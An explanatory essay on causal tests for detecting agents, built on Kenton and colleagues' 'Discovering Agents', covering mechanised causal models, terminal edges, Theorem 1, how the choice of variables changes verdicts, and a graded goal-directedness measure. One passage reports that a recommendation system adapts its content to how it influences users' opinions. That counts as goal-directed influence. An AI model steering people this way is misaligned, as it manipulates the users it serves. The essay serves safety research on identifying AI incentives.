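# How the choice of variables and level of detail affects causal tests for agents

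## Causal models and the idea of testing for an agent

A causal test for agents is an experiment to find out whether a system contains an agent, meaning something that acts in order to bring about results. The experimenter changes how the world responds to the system's actions and checks whether the system changes its rule for choosing them. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues set out the best-known test of this kind in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Safety researchers draw causal diagrams of AI systems to work out what those systems have an incentive to do, but they have often just assumed which part of the diagram is the agent. Kenton and colleagues wanted to identify the agent by experiment.

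The test in *Discovering Agents* needs a list of variables before it can start, and a person has to write that list. The abstract of the 2023 journal version added the qualification that the method finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) repeats this qualification.

Two people can study the same system, list different variables, run the same test and disagree about whether the system contains an agent. In a footnote to an essay on agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues mention the case of Mr Jones, who has a lawn and a sprinkler that has just broken. One observer lists only the sprinkler and the greenness of the grass, and finds no agent because Mr Jones can no longer affect either. A second observer lists the places in the garden where Mr Jones might walk and what he would find there,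 and probably does find an agent.

The two can settle that disagreement by comparing their lists of variables, since the sprinkler is obviously only part of Mr Jones's life. A disagreement is harder to settle when both lists look like fair descriptions of the same behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims that such cases exist, in which one plausible choice of variables identifies an agent and another rules it out. A frame here means the set of variables with their possible values. The test's verdict is whether any agent is present, how many there are, and which variables are decisions (what an agent chooses) and which are utilities (what it chooses for the sake of). The question is how far the verdict depends on the frame, and whether anything makes one frame the right one.

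### Variables, graphs and equations

A variable is a feature of a system that can take one of several values. For example, the knob on a gas grill can be set to off (0), low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the grill as its worked example and describes it with seven variables: whether the gas is connected, the knob, the gas level, the igniter, the flame, whether there is meat on the grill, and how well done the meat is.

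A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. For the grill, arrows run from the connection and the knob to the gas level, from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame and the presence of meat to how well done the meat is. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines direct causation relative to a set of variables: A directly causes B if changing A changes B while every other variable in the set stays fixed. Heat from the flame passes through a metal grate before it reaches the meat, but the flame still counts as a direct cause of how well done the meat is because the grate is not in the set.

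The graph shows which variables depend on which. Structural equations add how. For the grill there are three:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and meat is on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Where chance plays a part, each equation gets an extra unobserved input that supplies the randomness. The equations also depend on things outside the list of variables. For example, they hold only because there is plenty of oxygen for the flame.

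### Observing and intervening

Seeing that a variable has some value is different from giving it that value. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, uses the example of a sprinkler that is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on, and turns green 30% of the time when it is off. If a neighbour sees green grass, the chance that the sprinkler was on rises from 30% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30), or about 59%. If the neighbour paints the grass green instead, the chance stays at 30%, because the colour is then no evidence about the sprinkler.

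Both neighbours could start from the same table of probabilities for sprinkler and grass, but the table alone does not determine which calculation applies to painting. The arrow from the sprinkler to the grass determines this, because an intervention has effects only in the direction of the arrows. Formally, intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving all the other equations unchanged.

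Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use a three-level hierarchy introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association, which supports predictions about a system that no one intervenes on. The middle level is intervention, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is known. The test for agents works at the middle level because it needs the results of interventions but not the exact equations behind them.

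Interventions can also be hard or soft. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, while a soft one changes how the variable depends on those causes without removing the dependence. Eberhardt and Scheines illustrate the difference with income in *Interventions and Causal Inference*. If researchers assigned incomes at random, the intervention would be hard, because education and family background would no longer affect a person's income. If they instead added $10,000 a year to each person's existing income, education and background would still affect it, and the intervention would be soft. Soft interventions are the natural tool for studying agents, because changing how the world responds to an action usually means altering a dependence without removing it.

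### Mechanisms, and the assumption that they are independent

The variables so far are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion, such as whether the sprinkler is on this afternoon or whether the grass is green. A mechanism variable represents how an object-level variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of the grass is how it responds to water, which would be different for a hardier variety. The mechanism of the sprinkler is Mr Jones's habit of watering under some conditions and not others. The mechanism of a decision variable is called a decision rule, and an agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules. In the models that Kenton and colleagues use, every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable. They adapted these models from the games of Hammond and colleagues, but removed the labels marking in advance which variables were decisions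 and utilities, because the test has to identify them.

The effect of an intervention depends on which of the two levels the experimenter changes. If someone replants the lawn with grass that needs less water, and Mr Jones has time to notice, he may well water less from then on. This is a mechanism intervention. If someone dyes one patch of lawn after he has set the sprinkler for the day, that is an object-level intervention, and he cannot adapt his rule to it. Kenton and colleagues imagine the same situation repeated over many rounds. A mechanism intervention applies in every round, so the system can learn about it from earlier ones, whereas an object-level intervention changes a single round after the learning has settled down. The experimenter infers the rule from a large number of rounds (strictly, an infinite number).

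Most work on causality assumes that changing one mechanism changes no other, and that knowing one mechanism gives no knowledge of another. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the process behind a set of variables as made of autonomous modules "that do not inform or influence each other". The standard example is altitude and temperature. Weather stations in a mountainous country and a flat one have very different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both. Replacing one country's altitudes with the other's would not change that physics, and no one could work out the physics from a list of altitudes.

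Mr Jones violates both parts of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. He changes his watering rule when he has new grass, and someone who knows how much water the grass needs can guess fairly well how often he waters it. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow arrows between mechanisms, which this assumption forbids. They also warn statisticians that methods relying on independent mechanisms may go wrong wherever agents helped to produce the data, as is likely with sociological data and the data that reinforcement-learning systems generate during training.

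Identifying an agent takes more than finding an arrow between two mechanisms. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system has a component that predicts clicks from records of past users. If people came to react differently to what they saw, the component would make different predictions, so one mechanism responds to another. But the predicted click is not a decision. The experimenter also has to establish that the response occurs for the sake of something further along the arrows. Most of the paper's method, which it illustrates with a mouse looking for cheese, is designed to check this.

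### The firm and the rock

*Discovering Agents* informally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, meaning that an agent does something because it expects a result it wants.

A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits the definition. Suppose the firm has no costs and sells 100 − 2p units at a price of p. Its profit is p(100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of 25. Now suppose customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that sales are 100 − 4p. The firm would sell nothing at 25, and the best price is now 12.50. A firm that knows about the change will move its price towards 12.50. It changes its rule for choosing the price because charging 25 now has a different effect.

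By contrast, Kenton and colleagues do not count a rock as an agent if it happens to be just the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be optimal if the aim were to stop the water, but only by accident. If the pipe were widened, the rock would stay the same size.

The price and the rock are both ideal in their original circumstances, so observing them there would not tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues see the ability to distinguish such cases as the main advantage of their definition over one that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, which counts a system as an agent if an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. The 2018 definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also has trouble with very simple systems. A rule for a single choice between left and right can change when circumstances change, but the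 choice already has a description too short to compress.

This definition can miss an agent that doesn't know about a change. The firm adapts only if it finds out that its customers have changed. Otherwise it will keep charging 25, and its price will look no different from one on a forgotten tag. So if nothing adapts, the system may have no agent, or the experimenter may have failed to inform the agent of the change.

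The definition also places the agent inside the model, which is unusual. In ordinary causal research the agent is the person doing the experiment. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) treats the notion of an agent as needing no definition and requires only that agents stand outside the system, meaning that nothing inside it can cause changes in their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, identify an agent by the fact that its behaviour changes when other parts of the model change.

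### Fewer variables, coarser variables

There are two common ways to simplify a causal model. The first is marginalisation, which means dropping a variable and building its effects into the equations for the remaining ones. If we drop the flame from the grill model, the last two equations merge into one: Meat cooked = Gas level × Igniter × Meat on. The gas level and the igniter become direct causes of how well done the meat is, and every prediction about the six remaining variables stays the same. But we can no longer use the model to predict what would happen if someone poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match, because that is an intervention on the flame. The mechanism for the cooked meat also changes. It used to cover only how meat responds to a flame, and now it covers how gas burns as well. This matters for a test that works by changing mechanisms and observing how other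 mechanisms respond.

The second way is coarse-graining, which replaces detailed variables or values with fewer, less detailed ones. Suppose the flame keeps its place but has only the values "off" and "on", with "on" covering low, medium and high. An experimenter who sets the flame to "on" may now get rare, medium or well-done meat, depending on how the flame was lit, and the model cannot represent the difference. If the meat also has only two values, raw and cooked, then with meat on the grill, every way of setting the flame to "on" gives the same result, cooked meat. The theory of causal abstraction states exactly when a coarse-graining preserves the results of interventions. The difficulty with the flame is an example of a more general problem. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that a causal model cannot be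 checked against real outcomes until someone has determined which actions in the world correspond to which interventions in the model.

Every causal model needs a list of variables. The arrows run between variables on the list, "direct" means direct relative to the list, and holding everything else fixed means holding fixed everything else on the list. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most work on causality assumes that the variables are already given. They add that the right level of detail depends on the tasks and on which interventions are possible. In the slides by Carey and colleagues, the first step of the test for agents is likewise to choose the object-level and mechanism variables. The second step is causal discovery, which means inferring the arrows from data or experiments.

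Readers argued over how much the choice of variables matters in the comments under *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. One objected that somebody has to divide the world into parts before there are any causes to find, and that an AI might divide it differently from a human. The reply was that causation is objective once each variable has a definite procedure for measuring it and another for setting it, because anyone who then ran the experiment would get the same distribution of results. The objector responded with the example of a sprinkler that should run only when there is a violet cube on the lawn. Someone puts out a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but does not register as violet on the sprinkler's sensor, and the grass dies. The other side answered that the person and the sensor had different measuring procedures, and so were measuring different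 variables. If that is right, two people who agree on the variables, and on how to measure and set them, will get the same results from the same experiments, and a lasting disagreement about whether there is an agent must come from their choice of variables.

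## How the test turns experiments into a verdict

The test has two stages. The experimenter first intervenes on the variables in the frame and draws a graph of which variables respond to which, using what Kenton and colleagues call Algorithm 1. Algorithm 2 then converts this graph into a list of agents with their decisions and utilities, without further experiments. The standard example for both is a mouse in a row of three squares.

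The mouse starts in the middle square and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The frame has three object-level variables: the mouse's choice, its position after any slip, and whether it gets the cheese (1 if it does, 0 if not). The choice affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

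A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it arrives on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there. Its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left, so the best rule is to go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left. Going right now gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, and going left gives 0.70. Once the mouse has had enough rounds to learn about the change, it will go left.

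Changing the ice can also reverse the rule. If p falls to 0.25 while the cheese stays mostly on the right, the mouse does better by heading left, because it will probably slip and end up on the right. In general, heading right gives the mouse a ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½) chance of getting the cheese. Right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. If either is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference.

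So the mouse's rule depends on both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse wants only the cheese. The test therefore has to establish both that the rule changes and what the mouse changes it for.

### The model behind the test

Kenton and colleagues describe such systems with a mechanised structural causal model, a set of structural equations that covers both the object-level variables and their mechanisms. The model of the mouse has six variables, because each of the three object-level variables has one mechanism. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of the position is the ice (the value of p), and the mechanism of the cheese is its placement (the value of q).

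Arrows can run between object-level variables, between mechanisms, or from a mechanism to its own object-level variable. Arrows between mechanisms can form a loop, unlike those between object-level variables. For example, if two firms each adapt their pricing rule to the other's, an arrow runs in each direction between the two rules.

A loop can give the equations more than one solution. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a couple who would rather go out together than apart, though one prefers the opera and the other football. Three pairs of rules solve the equations. Both always choose the opera, both always choose football, or each picks their own favourite two times in three. Kenton and colleagues assume there is only one solution, but their experiments avoid most of the problem anyway because they fix every mechanism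 except the one being observed.

### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 starts with a procedure called leave-one-out discovery. The experimenter changes one variable, holds all but a second variable fixed, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does under at least one setting of the fixed variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first variable to the second. Repeating this for every pair in both directions takes 30 checks for the mouse's six variables.

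There is no arrow from the choice to the cheese, because once the experimenter has fixed the mouse's position, the direction it chose does not affect whether it eats. There is an arrow from the ice to the decision rule, because with q at 0.9, changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse go left instead of right. The placement of the cheese also has an arrow to the decision rule, but it has none to the ice, because moving the cheese does not change the floor.

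Finding an arrow is easier than ruling one out. If q were one half, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice, and an experimenter who tried only that value would miss the arrow. Ruling an arrow out means trying every setting of the other variables. Replying to a reader's question under a post summarising Kenton and colleagues' work, Kenton estimated that the computation needed grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the number of settings grows much faster. With 10 two-valued variables, each pair leaves 8 others to fix, in 256 combinations. With 20 variables, there are 262,144 combinations for each pair. Faster methods exist, though they usually need extra assumptions. Kenton suggested using fewer, coarser variables when the test needs too much computation, so the computing resources an experimenter has can affect the choice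 of frame.

The graph also has to fit the definition of a mechanised model. Algorithm 1 stops with an error if an object-level variable has two mechanisms, or if an arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The second error would occur if the mouse revised its rule in response to something that happened in the same round.

### Terminal edges

The rest of Algorithm 1 identifies which arrows between mechanisms are terminal edges. A terminal edge goes from the mechanism of something an agent values for its own sake to the decision rule the agent adapts to pursue it.

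To find these edges, the experimenter removes the effects of a variable and checks whether a response remains. This is done with a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. For example, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese in half of all rounds, no matter where the mouse ends up. The intervention has to be on the mechanism so that the mouse can learn about it and adapt.

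An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it affects. It is enough for the response to survive one way of making the cut.
- V's mechanism does not respond to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut V off from everything it affects. This has to hold for every way of making the cut.

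The arrow from the ice to the decision rule is not terminal, because the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese. The mouse's position affects only the cheese, so the experimenter cuts that link by giving out cheese in half of all rounds regardless of position. The mouse then has no reason to care whether it slips, and it stops adapting to changes in p. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake, perhaps because it was warm, would keep adapting to changes in p, and its position would count as a utility.

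The arrow from the placement of the cheese to the decision rule, by contrast, meets both conditions, so it is terminal. The cheese affects nothing else in the frame, so the experimenter has nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to q. The experimenter then cuts the choice off from the position, for instance by carrying the mouse to the right-hand square in every round. The choice now makes no difference to the mouse's chance of cheese, so moving the cheese no longer changes the rule.

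The predicted clicks in Kenton and colleagues' recommendation system do not count as a decision because they fail the condition that the response must disappear. The system recommends the content that its model of the user predicts will get the most clicks. These predictions respond to changes in how people react, but they affect nothing further in the frame. Since there are no effects to cut, the response remains and the arrow is not terminal.

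### Algorithm 2: from arrows to agents

Algorithm 2 produces a game graph, a causal graph that labels each object-level variable as a decision, a utility or chance, and assigns the decisions and utilities to agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point.

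The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from the placement of the cheese to the decision rule. The choice is therefore a decision variable, the cheese is a utility variable, the position is a chance variable, and there is one agent. If X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, the graph has no terminal edges and the system has no agents.

The grouping rule matters when there are several decisions. Kenton and colleagues consider an AI system that makes two successive decisions, either of which a human can override. Terminal edges run from a single utility to both decision rules, so Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent. The system also adapts to how the human overrides it, but the edges representing this adaptation are not terminal, because being overridden affects the system's choices only through the utility.

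A game graph leaves out the arrows between mechanisms that appear in the graph from Algorithm 1. This omission matters for the recommendation system. In 2021, Tom Everitt and other researchers argued that a system of this kind was safe because its game graph showed no incentive to influence users' opinions. But if the model of the user comes from past records, the full graph has an arrow from the way opinions change to the predicted clicks, and another from the predicted clicks to the rule for recommending content. The system therefore adapts its recommendations to how they influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. They conclude that a game graph is a reliable guide to incentives only if no mechanisms except decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

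### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Suppose a system really is a game, with its own agents, decisions and utilities, and an experimenter who doesn't know which variables are which runs both algorithms on it. According to Kenton and colleagues' Theorem 1, the resulting game graph will match the real one exactly if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Paths from its decisions to its utilities link them all into a single group, and no other agent shares any of them.
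2. Every agent always uses the best rule for its utilities, given the other agents' rules. This holds after any change to the mechanisms and in any situation the agent might face.
3. If several rules are equally good, an agent always chooses between them by the same fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and the agents can learn about the change.

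The proof shows how an experimenter can identify any decision. The experimenter first arranges the variables between the decision and the utility so that the utility equals the decision, which is either 0 or 1. The agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last link, so that a decision of 0 gives a utility of 1, and the agent switches to 0. If the experimenter instead cuts off the decision's effects, every decision rule is equally good, and the agent's fixed order of preference among rules keeps it from switching. The response therefore persists and disappears in the cases that the definition of a terminal edge requires. Variables that are not utilities can't have outgoing terminal edges, because they affect an agent's utility only through their effects, and no agent has a reason to respond once the experimenter has cut those effects.

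The proof that nothing else gets the label "decision" is much shorter. It relies on the assumption that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. Anyone who already accepts that an agent is a system that adapts when its actions have different effects can easily grant this, because an incoming terminal edge is the sign of such adaptation. Someone who thinks agents must also have beliefs, for example, could accept every experimental result and still reject the label.

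The assumption that agents always use the best rule is too strong for most real animals and AI systems. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning right would not respond to the cheese, so the experimenter would not identify it as an agent. Hammond and colleagues show how to model agents that settle for a rule within a small margin of the best one, but Theorem 1 does not cover them. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 still finds a decision. The frame must include the utility or something on the path to it, and that variable must be important enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also have interventions that change the agent's best policy, and must make them in a way the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the algorithm may also label other variables as decisions by mistake.

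The definition of an agent has to be restricted in some way because, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, every variable perfectly maximises a utility that stays the same whatever happens. By that standard, even the rock in the pipe is an agent. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that always responds rationally to its utility and behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock never behaves differently, so it doesn't qualify.

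Theorem 1 also takes the frame as given. The real game graph and the one the experimenter recovers have the same variables, and the theorem gives no reason to choose those variables over others. An experimenter who left the cheese out of the mouse's frame would be trying to recover a different game graph. If the assumptions hold in both frames, two experimenters can get different verdicts and each be right about their own variables.

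### Presence, number and labels

All three parts of a verdict depend on the terminal edges. An agent is present if the experimenter finds at least one, and the number of agents is the number of separate groups the edges form. The labels "decision" and "utility" depend on where the edges start and end.

In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' post, Kenton expected that switching to coarser variables would not change the verdict on whether an agent is present, but could change the number of agents and the labels. Kenton had no results on this at the time, though one of the paper's examples, a learning system called an actor-critic, has two agents in a detailed frame and one in a coarser frame.

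The number can also be wrong even when the variables are fine. An assistance game is a model of a robot that helps a person without being told what the person wants. The person knows their preference and makes two decisions. The robot also makes two, based on what it sees the person do. All four decisions affect one utility that the person and the robot share. For example, a person who wants one of two drinks, tea or coffee, might take down a tin, and the robot might see the tin and start making the drink. Both do well if the person gets the drink they wanted.

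Terminal edges run from the shared utility to all four decision rules. These edges connect everything into one group, so Algorithm 2 finds one agent where there are two. It still detects that an agent is present and correctly labels the four decisions and the utility. The game breaks Theorem 1's assumption that agents share no utilities, so the error doesn't contradict the theorem. Kenton and colleagues believe that the arrows from Algorithm 1 are correct here too, and that the grouping rule causes the error.

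Giving the person and the robot a utility variable each would not solve this problem. Jørgensen and colleagues show why with an example of two agents, one who wants more bicycles in the world and one who wants fewer. Separate utility variables for these agents would be connected logically, not causally, so no one could change one independently of the other. Jørgensen and colleagues instead treat a utility as a function of the variables in the frame, not as a variable itself. The bicycle example also exposes a problem with Algorithm 2. If the frame had a single variable for the number of bicycles, terminal edges would connect it to both agents' decision rules, and the algorithm would count the two opponents as one agent. This is because the grouping rule considers which decision rules respond to a mechanism, but ignores whether they respond in opposite directions.

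Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help to separate agents with a shared utility. In Hammond and colleagues' definition, an agent has sufficient recall if the best rules for its decisions do not depend on each other in a circle. The assistance game has such a circle, because the person's best rule for choosing a tin depends on how the robot interprets tins, and the robot's best rule for interpreting tins depends on how the person chooses them. A single agent that knew which drink it wanted would normally remember this at its next decision instead of having to work it out from a tin, so the circle is a sign that there are two agents. But the condition would not separate two agents who take turns and share all their information, because their rules form no circle, and it could also mistakenly identify one forgetful agent as two.

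The test can mislabel variables even in the right frame. Suppose a homeowner decides each night whether to keep a dog in the house, and a burglar decides whether to break in without knowing if the dog is there. The dog may bite the burglar, but it doesn't reduce what the homeowner loses in a break-in, so keeping it in the house on any one night makes no difference to the homeowner's losses. A habit of keeping it there does reduce them, because burglars learn about the habit and stay away. Kenton and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, in which an agent's decision rule affects its utility only by changing another agent's rule.

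Algorithm 2 finds the burglar but misses the homeowner, and labels both the dog and the homeowner's losses as chance. The test checks whether the homeowner's rule responds while the burglar's rule stays fixed, and the dog is useless against a burglar whose rule is fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues separately define first mover rationality, in which agents choose on the assumption that others will adapt to them. A homeowner who reasons this way has a good reason to keep the dog, but Theorem 1 assumes that agents do not reason this way.

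## What happens when variables are left out

Theorem 1 guarantees correct labels for the variables in a frame, but someone may reasonably choose fewer variables. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer to show what can happen then.

### Three models of one thermometer

A designer draws a blueprint (B), builders use it to make a thermometer (T), and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (C). The blueprint affects the thermometer, which affects whether the reading is correct.

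One modeller includes all three variables: the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its reading. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the builders followed a different convention for reading blueprints, which is a change to the thermometer's mechanism, or if people measured temperature on another scale, which is a change to the mechanism for correctness. But the designer cares about the builders' convention only because it affects the reading, so the convention wouldn't matter if every reading counted as correct. The test therefore labels the blueprint a decision, the correctness of the reading a utility, and the thermometer a chance variable.

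A second modeller, who isn't interested in blueprints, includes only the thermometer and the correctness of its reading. The builders would produce a different thermometer if the scale changed, so the test labels the thermometer a decision and correctness a utility. A third modeller includes only the blueprint and the thermometer, and the test then labels the blueprint a decision and the thermometer a utility.

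The thermometer is a chance variable in one model, a decision in another and a utility in the third. Kenton and colleagues find each labelling reasonable. The thermometer can be a decision because somebody decided to make a particular kind, and a utility because it is also natural to say that the designer chose a blueprint to get the right kind.

The first two modellers seem to disagree about a fact, because a change of scale alters T's mechanism in the second model and leaves it alone in the first. But T's mechanism is a different thing in each. In the first model it is the way builders turn a given blueprint into a thermometer, P(T | B). In the second it is how often they build each kind of thermometer, P(T). The two are related by a sum over all possible blueprints b:

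P(T) = Σ P(T | B = b) × P(B = b)

The last factor comes from the designer's decision rule, which becomes part of T's mechanism when the second modeller drops the blueprint. Suppose people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The builders follow blueprints exactly as before, but the designer draws new ones, so they build Fahrenheit thermometers. The first modeller holds the designer's rule fixed while checking whether T's mechanism responds, and finds that it doesn't. The second modeller can't hold the rule fixed separately, because it is part of the mechanism being observed.

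Kenton and colleagues describe a general pattern they call the relativism of variable types. If a frame omits a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the test labels those variables as decisions. If a frame omits a utility but includes its parents, the test labels the parents as utilities. The pattern has exceptions, several of which occur in the example of the mouse on the ice.

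### The mouse with variables missing

The full frame for the mouse contains its choice, its position and the cheese, with p = 0.75 (the chance of not slipping) and q = 0.9 (the chance that the cheese is on the right). Kenton and colleagues published the verdict only for the full frame, but their definitions also determine the verdict for every smaller one. Working through them gives these results:

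| Variables in the frame | Decision | Utility | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese | Position |
| Choice, cheese | Choice | Cheese | None |
| Choice, position | Choice | Position | None |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese | None |
| Any one variable alone | None | None | That variable |

When the model includes only the choice and the cheese, the mechanism of the cheese also covers the ice. If the experimenter swaps the chances of cheese for going right and going left, the mouse goes left. The experimenter must then check that this response disappears when the choice has no effect on the cheese, for example by comparing giving out cheese in half of all rounds with giving it out in nine tenths, regardless of direction. The mouse has no reason to change direction between the two, so the edge is terminal.

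When the model includes only the choice and the position, the experimenter sees the mouse switch from right to left as p falls from 0.75 to 0.25. In the full frame, this response was not terminal, because it disappeared when the experimenter cut the link from position to cheese. The smaller model leaves out that link, so the experimenter can't cut it, and the mouse appears to want to be in the right-hand square for its own sake. If q were 0.1, the labels would be the same, but the mouse would appear to want the left-hand square.

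If the model includes only the mouse's position and the cheese, the mechanism of the position is the share of rounds in which the mouse ends up on the right. When q is 0.9, the mouse heads right and ends up there in 75% of rounds. When q is 0.1, it heads left but slips to the right in 25% of rounds. The share changes with q, but it stops changing if the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets cheese, so the test labels the position a decision.

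This label is odd, because something that could choose the position directly would always choose the right-hand square and get the cheese 90% of the time, whereas the mouse gets it 70% of the time. Theorem 1 assumes that agents always use the best rule available, so it doesn't support the label. Algorithm 2 still assigns the label because the position responds to the cheese in the required way.

A frame with only one variable has only one mechanism, so it can have no arrows between mechanisms and no agent. The other four frames each contain exactly one agent, and only the labels differ.

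### Conditions the frame does not record

An experimenter who leaves the cheese out of the frame still has to put it somewhere, and the placement can determine whether the test finds an agent. Suppose the frame contains only the choice and the position, and q stays at 0.5 throughout. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the test finds no agent. This is an exception to the pattern that the parents of an omitted utility become utilities, because the position is a parent of the cheese but does not become a utility.

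The test can also fail to find an agent when the mouse's choice is left out. Suppose the frame contains only the mouse's position and the cheese's location, and p stays at 0.5. The mouse then ends up on the right in half of all rounds, whichever way it heads. Moving the cheese doesn't change this share, so the test finds no agent.

Neither problem arises in the full frame, because p and q are the mechanisms of variables on the list, so the experimenter has to try other values of both. When a variable is left off the list, its mechanism becomes a background condition, like the oxygen that the gas grill needs but its equations omit. The test then doesn't require the experimenter to vary that mechanism.

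An ideal mouse ignores a change in the ice only when q is exactly one half, but a real mouse would have trouble with nearby values too. If q is 0.51 and p is 0.75, going right gives a 50.5% chance of cheese and going left gives 49.5%. The mouse would need roughly 20,000 tries in each direction for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A real mouse would probably not adapt, and the experimenter would probably not detect the difference.

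### Adaptation without an agent

Adding a variable for the cheese's location in each round gives two stranger results. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese before it moves, and gets the cheese if they end up in the same square.

An experimenter might include the mouse's choice, its position and the location of the cheese, but leave out whether the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse adapts to where the cheese usually is, and the location affects none of the other included variables. The test therefore labels the location a utility, even though the mouse can't move the cheese. If the experimenter adds a variable for whether the mouse gets the cheese, the test labels the location a chance variable instead.

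Another experimenter might include only the mouse's choice and the location of the cheese. When the cheese goes from being mostly on the right to mostly on the left, the mouse changes direction. The test is meant to detect this adaptation, but it finds no agent. The mouse's choice affects no other variable in this frame, so it fails the test for the same reason as the recommendation system's predicted clicks.

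A variable with no effects in the frame cannot count as a decision. This is why Kenton and colleagues require the frame to include either a utility or something on the path to it. The same rule also limits their claim about omitted decisions. The mouse's paw prints, for example, are an effect of its choice, just as its position is. But if the prints affect nothing in the frame, they remain a chance variable when the experimenter drops the choice.

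In the case of Mr Jones's sprinkler, the variable left out is a way for Mr Jones to act. A frame with only the sprinkler and the grass contains an agent while the sprinkler works but none once it breaks, even though Mr Jones has not changed. An experimenter whose frame included his route around the garden could still detect him, for example by moving a bench into the shade and checking whether he walks there instead.

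In their essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that can act, though they note that some people would call a completely paralysed person an agent. By their definition the negative result is correct, but it applies only to what Mr Jones can do with a sprinkler.

### A measure that comes in degrees

These verdicts are all yes-or-no, so a small change in the choice of variables or level of detail can reverse them. A graded measure might seem less sensitive. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which needs no mechanism variables. A system scores highly if assuming it pursues some goal makes its behaviour much easier to predict.

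To calculate a score, the experimenter first picks the variables that might be decisions and the target variables that the system might be optimising. A utility function over the targets assigns a number to each outcome. For each level of success the system could achieve, the experimenter then finds the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids adding assumptions about the behaviour beyond its level of success. The score is the average log probability that whichever of these policies best predicts the system's choices assigns to them, minus the log probability from guessing at random.

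In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. In a single choice like this one, the most random policies choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how strongly the mouse pursues the goal. Setting β to ln 2 makes going towards the cheese four times as likely as going away, which matches the mouse. The score is:

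0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

These scores depend on the target variables. If the only target is which side the mouse ends up on, the mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0. It ends up on each side half the time, so assuming it prefers one side predicts its moves no better than a coin toss. If the targets also include the location of the cheese, a utility function can reward the mouse for being on the same side as the cheese, and the score returns to 0.69.

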